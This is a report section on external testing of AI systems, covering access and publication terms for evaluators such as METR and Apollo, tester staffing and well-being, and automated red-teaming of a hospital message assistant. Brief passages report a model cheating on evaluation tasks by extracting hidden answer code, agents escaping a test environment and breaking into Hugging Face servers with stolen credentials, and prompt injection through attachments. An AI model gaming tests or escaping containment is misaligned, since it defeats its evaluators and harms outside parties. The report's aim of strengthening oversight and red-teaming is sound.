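From February to May 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pairs had to work out what counted as failure in each application, and often had to create their own test data. They learned to test an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. For the message assistant, that would mean checking whether the sorting step, which runs before GPT-4 writes anything, had misclassified an emergency. In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

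The European Union has legal authority that AISI and CAISI lack. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to evaluate them and, since August 2026, fine developers. In 2025 the Commission's AI Office put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with this work, covering risks such as weapons, hacking and manipulation. The contracts give the office specialists it would struggle to hire itself, but they mainly concern models rather than the applications built on them.

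### Why some programmes last

AISI's programme has proved the most repeatable. It has permanent staff, several years of funding and reusable software, and it asks similar questions about each new model. Developers also have a reason to return, because AISI shows them weaknesses they can fix before criminals find them. CAISI has repeated its tests too, but its publications have depended on which administration was in office.

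The NIST and defence exercises look more like one-off events. Each had to assemble a large group of people to test a particular set of systems, and neither created a permanent team responsible for testing the next version. NIST's exercise also lost much of its value because the report was not published. Singapore avoided some of these problems by moving from a pilot to a standing scheme and by working with deployers who needed the results for their own products. It is too early to tell whether the EU's contracted testing will be a one-off or will continue.

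A government could afford to test AI medical assistants every year. Ten testers paid AISI's highest salary below senior leadership would cost £1.45 million a year before overheads, about 2% of the institute's current budget. They could test the few products that most hospitals use, in all the main languages that patients write in, and report the faults to each supplier for repair.

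## Arranging access, publication rights and legal protection

A hospital has even less influence over OpenAI and Epic than AISI has over the developers whose models it tests, so before planning a round, the hospital's testers should find out what they will be able to see. Skill can't fully make up for missing access. For example, a tester who sees only an assistant's replies often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it.

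### What each level of access can show

| What the tester can use | What a test can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What a user or attacker can get from it today | Whether the model or a filter produced a refusal |
| An unreleased model | Faults the developer can still fix before launch | How the finished product will behave |
| A model without safeguards | The harm it could do if its safeguards failed | How hard the safeguards are to get past |
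| Visible reasoning (text the model writes before it answers) | Signs that it noticed the test or misread the request | Whether the text includes everything that affected the answer |
| Internal documents and logs | Whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Staff | How the company makes decisions in practice | Whether the people interviewed are candid |

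Testers had a great deal of trouble with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how classifiers screened each prompt for questions about hacking, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them. Testers who connected their own software got a refusal unless they chose to send the prompt to the weaker model.

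The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% with the weaker model's help and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, which moved it from second place to 94th. Its overall score across Vals AI's tests hardly changed (75.14% against 74.92%), so a customer looking only at that number would have missed the problem. Neither science score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, but the lower one is still useful to deployers. For example, a hospital whose assistant ran on such a model would need to know whether messages about infections or medicines set off the filter.

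Anthropic also kept all prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which relies on secret test questions, declined to run its verified tests on those terms. Software may eventually remove this obstacle. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites three Google DeepMind researchers who describe a form of testing in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The paper also mentions a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute.

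OpenAI gave more access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, for its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received both the final model and a version without safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning and written answers to questions about risk. It still couldn't reliably estimate its main measure, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

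METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed similar misbehaviour internally and reported it. But a later model that appears to misbehave less might only have learned to hide it better. METR says that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, gives further reasons for outside evaluators to work within AI companies. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but METR's difficulties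 support that conclusion.

Reviewers can get access to documents and staff without working on site. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied existing internal material, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. This kind of review can check whether a company's argument is coherent, though the company still chooses most of the evidence.

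### What testers of an application need

A hospital's testers need the message assistant's complete instructions, because a fault may come from a sentence that someone at the hospital wrote. They also need a list of every tool and data source the assistant can use, with the permissions for each. They rarely need to inspect OpenAI's training runs. Their test accounts should include at least two patients and a clinician, since a tester with only one patient's account can't properly check whether the assistant reveals another patient's record.

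Testers should attack a copy that has the same model version, instructions and filters as the live assistant. The copy needs invented patients, each with a different made-up phrase in their chart, so that software can spot a leak as soon as the phrase appears in someone else's reply. It also needs a dummy calendar and dummy outgoing mail, because a successful attack could otherwise cancel a real scan. Logs of every step help testers see whether the sorting, the chart lookup or the draft went wrong.

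The copy must also be unable to reach real systems. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground in July 2026. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for information they needed for a task. A hospital should leave working passwords out of its test copy and block all the copy's internet connections except the one to the model.

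Epic would have to build much of this, and the suppliers' terms may forbid attacks on their services. The hospital should therefore get written permission to test before it buys the assistant, and the permission should cover any outside testers it hires.

### Who decides what readers learn

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was about confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The informal understanding worked in this case, but readers can't know whether it would hold if a finding were very damaging.

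An evaluator may soften a report even when the company doesn't insist. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that a planned two-day visit became three visits totalling six days. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information.

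The researchers stood by their findings and said the edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they admitted that worries about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

Short visits also limit the evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

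Letting evaluators judge redactions helps, but an agreement should also let them comment on omissions, because a company that only summarises its evidence has nothing to redact. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, and METR assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered a text that had no redactions for METR to comment on, but that summarised internal tests and a staff survey Anthropic had not published. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

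METR used a different arrangement when it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then decide what non-public evidence the public report disclosed. But the companies had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR (2026).

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators access similar to that of employees. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to do it.

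Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

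Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the result of its talks with METR on 15 October. Anthropic says it wants to account publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine the material privately and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

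Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they hide. Reuters describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
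|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can dispute | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The consulting company Accenture is also working with Anthropic through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights.

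Reports differ on what METR's staff can read. Reuters says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. An earlier version of the Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of the architecture as material that Anthropic can redact from a report. The contract should state whether such material is withheld from evaluators or only redacted from their reports, because evaluators can take into account what they have read even if they can't publish it.

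Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues in safety research, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and follow long-established procedures. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank inspectors also work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR. (METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free use of models.)

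Six people can still do valuable work if they pick a few important claims and test them thoroughly. Their reports should list what they had no time to examine.

### OpenAI's October dismissals

In early October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post included in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI blamed how he had communicated with METR but gave no details, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. All three said OpenAI's stated reasons were pretexts.

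OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company also refers to a breach of trust beyond what their open letter described. It denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI gave no details of the breach, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

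Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its other employees may now avoid outside evaluators because they don't know which conversation could get them fired. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni also feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. That did not happen, but METR's access was narrow.

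### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Their access can include saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor gets only what OpenAI has agreed for its task. Most of the details below come from thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length:

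| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour | METR sets its own priorities within this run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not yet settled |
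| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by analysing models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If Apollo removes information, it can explain how the omission affects its conclusions.

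The rules on talking to staff are tighter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

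An employee could hardly report a problem in confidence under these rules. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station that staff help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak said OpenAI was quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise". According to thezvi, none of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

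OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, notes that OpenAI often also approves each member of the assessor's team, and objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. Different terms are reasonable for different tasks, since Transluce doesn't need everything Goodfire uses to judge the quality of some tests. The criticism of the word "independent" is more convincing for Goodfire, whose main readers will be the researchers it is helping.

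METR's agreement with Anthropic lets its staff look into risks, incidents and safety practices across the company, but under its agreement with OpenAI, the first assessment covers one training run. If METR later reports more problems at Anthropic, that may only be because it could investigate more there.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most people who find faults in AI products have no agreement with the developer. A university researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may break its terms of use. She could lose her account during the study or, less likely, face a lawsuit.

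*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Because developers could use account approval to exclude critics, the paper suggests that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for applicants, and that anyone who loses an account should be able to appeal.

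Speakers at a workshop that October also called for such protection, according to an account on Princeton's blog Freedom to Tinker. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that conventional security has rules on whom to tell about a fault and when, but that he had no equivalent for AI models. If a fault affects a model that many companies use, it isn't clear whether the finder should tell the developer, the deployers or all of them.

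Suppose someone discovers that hidden text in an attachment makes the message assistant give false advice. OpenAI may need to retrain the model, Epic may need to change how the software handles attachments, and every hospital that uses it needs a warning. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and shared infrastructure that passes each report to everyone the flaw affects. At the 2024 workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a related framework that includes a way to settle disputes over whether something is a flaw. Shared infrastructure would be especially useful to a small hospital, which would otherwise depend on its supplier to tell it about the flaw.

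OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that promise not to take legal action over security research that follows their rules. A study of bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research, so these promises may not cover it. A researcher should check whether the current wording covers her method and protects her account. A hospital can publish a similar promise for its own assistant, but it can't make that promise on behalf of OpenAI, Epic or a public prosecutor.

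### What the EU Code asks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers severe, large-scale risks from the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Before release, signatories are supposed to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. After release, they should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. That access should include any visible reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

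Signatories also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing and publishing. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure policy. Developers may not train models on the evaluators' test material without permission.

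This comes close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it covers only evaluators who have been through the developer's application process, so an uninvited researcher can't rely on it. The Code also doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate or how much access is appropriate. It places no duties on hospitals that use the models, and an evaluator who wants to test the message assistant still needs the hospital's permission.

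### Clauses for a workable agreement

The agreement should start from a claim that the evaluator could disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends designing assessments around a developer's specific safety claims. For the hospital, "the assistant never reveals one patient's record to another" is a better basis for a contract than "the assistant is secure". METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

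| Subject | What the agreement should provide |
|---|---|
| Scope | The claims to test, the exact version of the system, and freedom to follow up unexpected findings |
| Access | A list of models, tools, documents and logs, with anything off limits named in advance |
| Time | A minimum testing period that starts when the access works, and an extension if material arrives late |
| Test copy | Invented data, no route to real systems, and a named person who can stop the test |
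| Staff | Private interviews, and written rules on what employees may discuss |
| Test material | No training on the evaluator's prompts, and a date for deleting them |
| Security | Protection of confidential material, with reasonable limits on work for competitors |
| Publication | A deadline for the company's comments, after which the evaluator may publish |
| Redactions | A short list of permitted reasons, and the right to disclose and dispute each redaction |
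| Independence | No shares in the company, and no payment or future access that depends on the result |
| Repairs | A date for the company's response to each finding, and access for a retest |
| Legal protection | No lawsuits or account bans for agreed testing, including by subcontractors |

Evaluators can make the security clause easier to agree on by describing their safeguards. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes phishing-resistant logins, a list of permitted software, and controls that let researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. A company that still refuses access can explain which risk these measures do not cover.

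The redaction clause needs a way to resolve disagreements. The two sides could agree in advance on a lawyer or technical expert to read the disputed passage and decide within ten working days. Anthropic's rule, which lets METR object in public, is cheaper and may work for a well-known evaluator. A small firm that tests a hospital's software would probably get less attention if it objected, so it needs an arbitrator more.

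The published report should state which of these terms applied. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international network of government institutes, recommends giving readers enough information to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. For the message assistant, this includes whether the testers could see its instructions and whether Epic approved the text.

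A hospital group should ask for these clauses while it is still choosing between suppliers, because Epic has much less reason to agree once the assistant is running in every clinic.

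## Finding, paying and protecting testers

A contract can give testers access to the message assistant, but the hospital group still has to find testers with the right skills. It needs someone who can hide instructions in an attachment, someone who knows why a fever is dangerous after chemotherapy, and someone who writes Turkish the way patients do. A team of three is unlikely to have all these skills.

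However, the group's three person-years of testing can come from far more than three people. Two full-time testers and 40 others who each give 40 hours a year would supply the same amount of time.

### Which roles applications can share

| Role | Work on the message assistant | Can other applications share the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialist | Plants instructions, checks what the assistant can reach | Yes |
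| Machine-learning engineer | Writes scripts, repeats attempts, separates chance from real change | Yes |
| Subject expert | Recognises a fluent reply that could injure someone | Only within the same field |
| Native speaker | Writes as patients write and judges the replies | Yes, in that language |
| Person from an affected group | Notices when the assistant treats people like them worse | Partly |
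| Coordinator | Arranges access and schedules, chases repairs | Yes |
| Severity judge | Rates findings on one scale | Yes, with an expert's advice |

Majumdar and colleagues argue for mixed teams of this kind because many failures come from a combination of technical and social factors. One person can fill several roles. For example, a Turkish-speaking oncology nurse could write the messages, judge the replies and explain to the severity judge what would happen to the patient. The severity judge should not work for the product group, and should rate findings from all 12 applications so that "severe" means the same thing in each.

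Subject experts can't replace users as testers. An engineer on a therapy chatbot told Ren and colleagues that the psychologists who advised his team didn't know how generative AI works. Sound questionnaires often left users confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot sent them. The hospital should therefore recruit some patients as well as doctors.

Testers from affected groups may notice faults that others miss, but they also have to read insults about their own group. A programme that relies on one Black tester to find racist replies gives that person the most unpleasant share of the work. Programmes should recruit several people from each group and let any of them decline a topic.

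### What testers earn

Even well-funded organisations struggle to find the most specialised testers. Business Standard reported that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider the organisation was short of talent rather than funds. METR then had about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. It has since raised more money, but that won't help much if it can't find people to hire.

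AISI's top pay below senior leadership is about $195,000, according to The New York Times, and METR's highest advertised salary is more than two and a half times that. AISI relies partly on people who accept a pay cut, and FedScoop describes the same recruiting problem at CAISI.

A hospital rarely needs people who can evaluate the most advanced models, so it can use the nurses and doctors it already employs. Its main cost is replacing them on the ward while they test. Prize contests are a poor guide to fair pay for outside testers, since they can work out to about $9 an hour. A Turkish-speaking doctor brought in from outside would reasonably expect at least her rate for an extra shift, with preparation and writing up paid as well. The hospital should also pay patients, or it will hear only from those who can afford to work for nothing.

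### The Pentagon's long shortage

The US military has struggled to staff red teams for much longer than AI companies have. Its cyber red teams attack networks and weapons systems during tests and exercises, as a hostile state might. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) relies on these teams and has repeatedly reported that there are too few.

DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, from its annual report for fiscal 2016, says that demand for red teams had more than doubled in seven years, while many of the best operators had left for private companies and a growing number of requests went unmet. *Cybersecurity* for fiscal 2017 describes a continuing shortfall, and the fiscal 2018 edition says that the best teams were overscheduled and several assessments had no red team. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021 calls the teams "stretched thin by high demand", and its *Cyber Assessment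 Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 reports rapid losses of experienced operators to industry.

Pay was one reason testers left. According to BloombergQuint's *The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Is Falling Behind*, the office warned that most of the Pentagon's cybersecurity jobs paid too little for the time and expertise they required. DOT&E also cited a more relaxed workplace in 2016, less travel in 2018 and working from home in 2022. A hospital that can't match a security company's salary may be able to offer some of these.

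The shortage also made the tests less informative. In 2018 some teams lacked the time to prepare the full range of attacks, and DOT&E warned that such assessments could give commanders false confidence. An overworked team at the hospital could create the same false confidence by trying only the attacks it already knows and reporting that none succeeded.

Some US military commands let a red team work on their networks over a long period rather than for a week or two. By 2016 these longer operations had uncovered serious weaknesses that more than a decade of short exercises had missed, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, considered them a more efficient use of scarce testers. The hospital could copy this by keeping two testers on the same application for several months.

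DOT&E also used a shared group of specialists from government teams, national laboratories, universities and industry to help ordinary red teams with difficult work, such as testing the F-35 fighter. This spread rare skills across more teams, but demand for the group kept growing, and it too had trouble keeping people. In 2022 DOT&E was still asking for much higher pay, faster hiring, more remote work and more automation.

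These measures evidently didn't end the shortage, although it might have been worse without them. In its public accounts, DOT&E described "numerous" departures but didn't say how many people left or stayed, and it was arguing for more resources at the time.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. The order removed most of the posts in the office that had been reporting the shortage of red teams, but it did not abolish the teams, which belong to the armed services. Military Times (2026), under the same headline, adds that two new units for cyber and space filled faster than most of the office. GAO, the congressional audit office, says DOT&E was still analysing its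 workforce and workload in June 2026.

### What the work does to people

Testers may also leave because the work is distressing. To find out whether a chatbot would help a stalker, a tester has to write as the stalker, read the answer and judge how useful it would be. If the chatbot refuses, she has to think of a more persuasive request. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says this work takes an "antagonistic imagination". Content moderators, who remove harmful posts from websites, see similar material, but testers also have to prompt the chatbot to produce it.

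Most messages to the hospital's assistant are harmless, but testers still have to play a patient who is planning suicide or a violent husband who wants to read his wife's record.

There is little research on the effects. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, proposed a workshop on testers' selection, working conditions and well-being, partly because few researchers, if any, had studied red-teaming itself. They also say that non-disclosure agreements often hide the practice. Their proposal contains no new data.

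The best data come from Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming. One interviewee had learned the language used in white supremacist blogs by reading them, then taught it to colleagues. Others described intrusive thoughts, guilt and constant alertness to danger outside work. The researchers also found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

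The survey found milder effects than the interviews. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, and respondents rated their sleep between fair and good. Across all 67 respondents, sleep was worse among people who spent more hours a week with the material (a correlation of 0.36, which would account for roughly 13% of the differences in sleep) or more hours at a stretch (0.43, or roughly 18%). These correlations can't show whether the material or simply the long hours caused the worse sleep. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with the material, and many of the others spent 30 to 40, so the effects of full-time red-teaming may be worse. Participants came through contacts and referrals, so the sample is a poor guide to how common the symptoms are.

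Testers may feel guilty about manipulating a machine, even when they know it is one. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people showed signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a virtual learner, although they knew she didn't exist. The stress was weaker when the learner communicated only by text, which suggests that testing voices and images may be harder on people than testing a chatbot. The paper also mentions an Anthropic study whose red-teamers felt positive about the work, so harm is not inevitable.

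Managers may also assign the worst material unfairly. One woman told Ren and colleagues that men at her company had left or moved to other work after testing for pornography, and that women gradually took over all of that testing. Managers thought women were less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one company, but any programme can check for the same pattern by recording who tests what.

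### How well the protections are supported

Pendse and colleagues looked for protections in occupations with similar strains, including acting, therapy and war photography. Actors use routines to step out of a role after a performance. A tester could similarly keep a separate account for attacks, close it at the end of a session and talk to colleagues about how the session felt. The argument is sensible, but the paper has no new data on whether these protections work for red-teamers.

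| Protection | Best evidence in these studies |
|---|---|
| Leaving the role and debriefing | Practice among actors |
| Varied assignments | Advice for social workers |
| Shorter sessions | Worse sleep among content workers with longer exposure |
| Talking to colleagues | Less distress among moderators who did so |
| Counselling | Less distress among moderators who had it available, but no significant link with using it |
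| Blurring images, slowing or muting recordings | Content workers' ratings of usefulness |
| Ready-made prompts | One tester found it reassuring not to have written them |
| News of what the testing fixed | Moderators' accounts of what motivated them |

Counselling may still help despite this result, because the people in greatest distress are probably the most likely to use it, which would hide a benefit. Similarly, moderators who talk to colleagues may have been less distressed to begin with. Finding out whether either one helps would require a trial that gives it to some testers before others and compares their sleep and distress.

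*AURA* tested its recommendations by showing them to 14 content workers in two workshops. The participants broadly agreed with them and worried mostly about how employers would carry them out. One feared that a career event would use up the hours her employer measured her on. The participants' agreement does not show that the recommendations reduce harm. They agreed least with three of the 11 problems the researchers had identified, including moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values.

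People don't always use the support they are offered. All the respondents to the *AURA* survey had access to professional help, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. An interviewee elsewhere in the study said the well-being sessions were not for vendors' staff. Pendse and colleagues report that some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared their employer would find out what they said. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support.

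The hospital should adopt cheap protections now rather than wait for better evidence. It can show recruits examples of the material before they agree to test, let them drop a topic without giving a reason, and limit a disturbing session to 90 minutes. The limit is a cautious guess, since no study has established a safe one. A paid half-hour with colleagues afterwards would add a third to the cost of the session. Patients and contractors should get the same support as employees, from someone who doesn't report to the testers' manager.

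### Where new testers could come from

Some ways of finding testers help within weeks, while others take years. The times below are rough estimates for a hospital group that starts with two experienced testers:

| Source | Time to effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short training for the group's own clinicians and interpreters | 2 to 6 weeks | They have little time to test |
| Secondment from another hospital or a security company | 1 to 3 months | The person goes back |
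| Specialists shared by several hospitals | 3 to 6 months | Everyone wants them before a launch |
| University clinic, where supervised students test real systems | 6 to 12 months | Students leave each year and need close supervision |
| Full training for newcomers | 2 years or more | Better-paid employers may hire them away |

Short training is the obvious first step for clinicians, who already have the knowledge that takes longest to acquire. It can also work for people without clinical knowledge. Ren and colleagues cite research in which prompt templates improved non-expert testers' results. They also interviewed a tester whose company recruits aggressive users of AI systems and places them among its professional red-teamers.

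Sharing specialists makes most sense for security and machine learning, where the same person can work on many applications. Hospitals should agree in advance who gets them when several launches happen at once, or the specialists will be overbooked like the Pentagon's teams. Universities can contribute methods as well as people. DOT&E worked with universities, national laboratories and military red teams in fiscal 2023 to develop ways of testing AI.

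Training is wasted if people soon leave. One worker in *AURA* saw no promotion ahead and described growth as "I get a new skill set and then leave this role." The hospital group could create a senior tester's post with higher pay, so that good testers can advance without having to manage staff. It could also reserve paid time for learning new attacks, which would improve the testing too.

### Keeping what leavers know

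Suppose a tester finds that the assistant misses chest pain when a patient mentions it after a long question about parking. An engineer fixes this by adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions. The tester leaves. Two years later, somebody shortens the instructions to save money and deletes the sentence because nobody remembers its purpose. The fault returns, and the new testers may take months to find it.

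Staff turnover makes this likely. If a quarter of testers, at random, leave each year, there is a 56% chance that the only tester who understands a fault will still be there after two years. If two testers understand it, the chance that at least one remains is 81%. Working in pairs therefore helps, but a reorganisation can break up a pair or a whole team at once. Ren and colleagues cite research on responsible-AI teams that identified such reorganisations as a threat to institutional memory.

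Written records are safer if they include what testers usually keep in their heads. For each finding, the team should record which attacks almost succeeded, which ideas failed, why the severity judge chose the rating, and which sentence, filter or permission now prevents the fault. If a sentence about chest pain prevents a fault, for example, a comment beside it should point to the finding so that an engineer sees it before deleting the sentence. Because the records contain working attacks, the team should restrict who can read them.

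New testers can check the records as part of their training. In their first week, they should pick five old findings and try to reproduce them on a saved copy of the faulty version, using only the notes. If they can't, the team should correct the notes while the person who wrote them still works there.

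## Dividing the work between people and software

If the notes on an old finding are good enough for a new tester to reproduce it, software usually can too, and it can send the same message 300 times overnight. Software can also write new attempts and grade the answers. The hospital group's three testers need this help because they can cover only about a tenth of their grid by hand, but bad grading can waste much of the time the software saves.

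### How an automated red team works

An automated red-teaming system has four main parts. A generator writes the attempts, the target is the system under test, a judge decides whether each answer is a failure, and a store keeps the results. The generator and the judge are often language models.

Suppose the message assistant can't see the calendar, so it must never confirm an appointment. A tester gives this rule to the generator, which writes a message in which an invented patient says she will come on Tuesday at ten unless she hears otherwise. The target, a test copy of the assistant, drafts a reply that ends "See you on Tuesday!" The judge compares the draft with the rule and marks a failure. The store records the message, the draft, the verdict and the version of the assistant. The generator then writes variations, such as one in Turkish or one that mentions the appointment in the middle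 of a question about parking. A person checks the failures, and after the assistant is fixed, the software resends every stored message.

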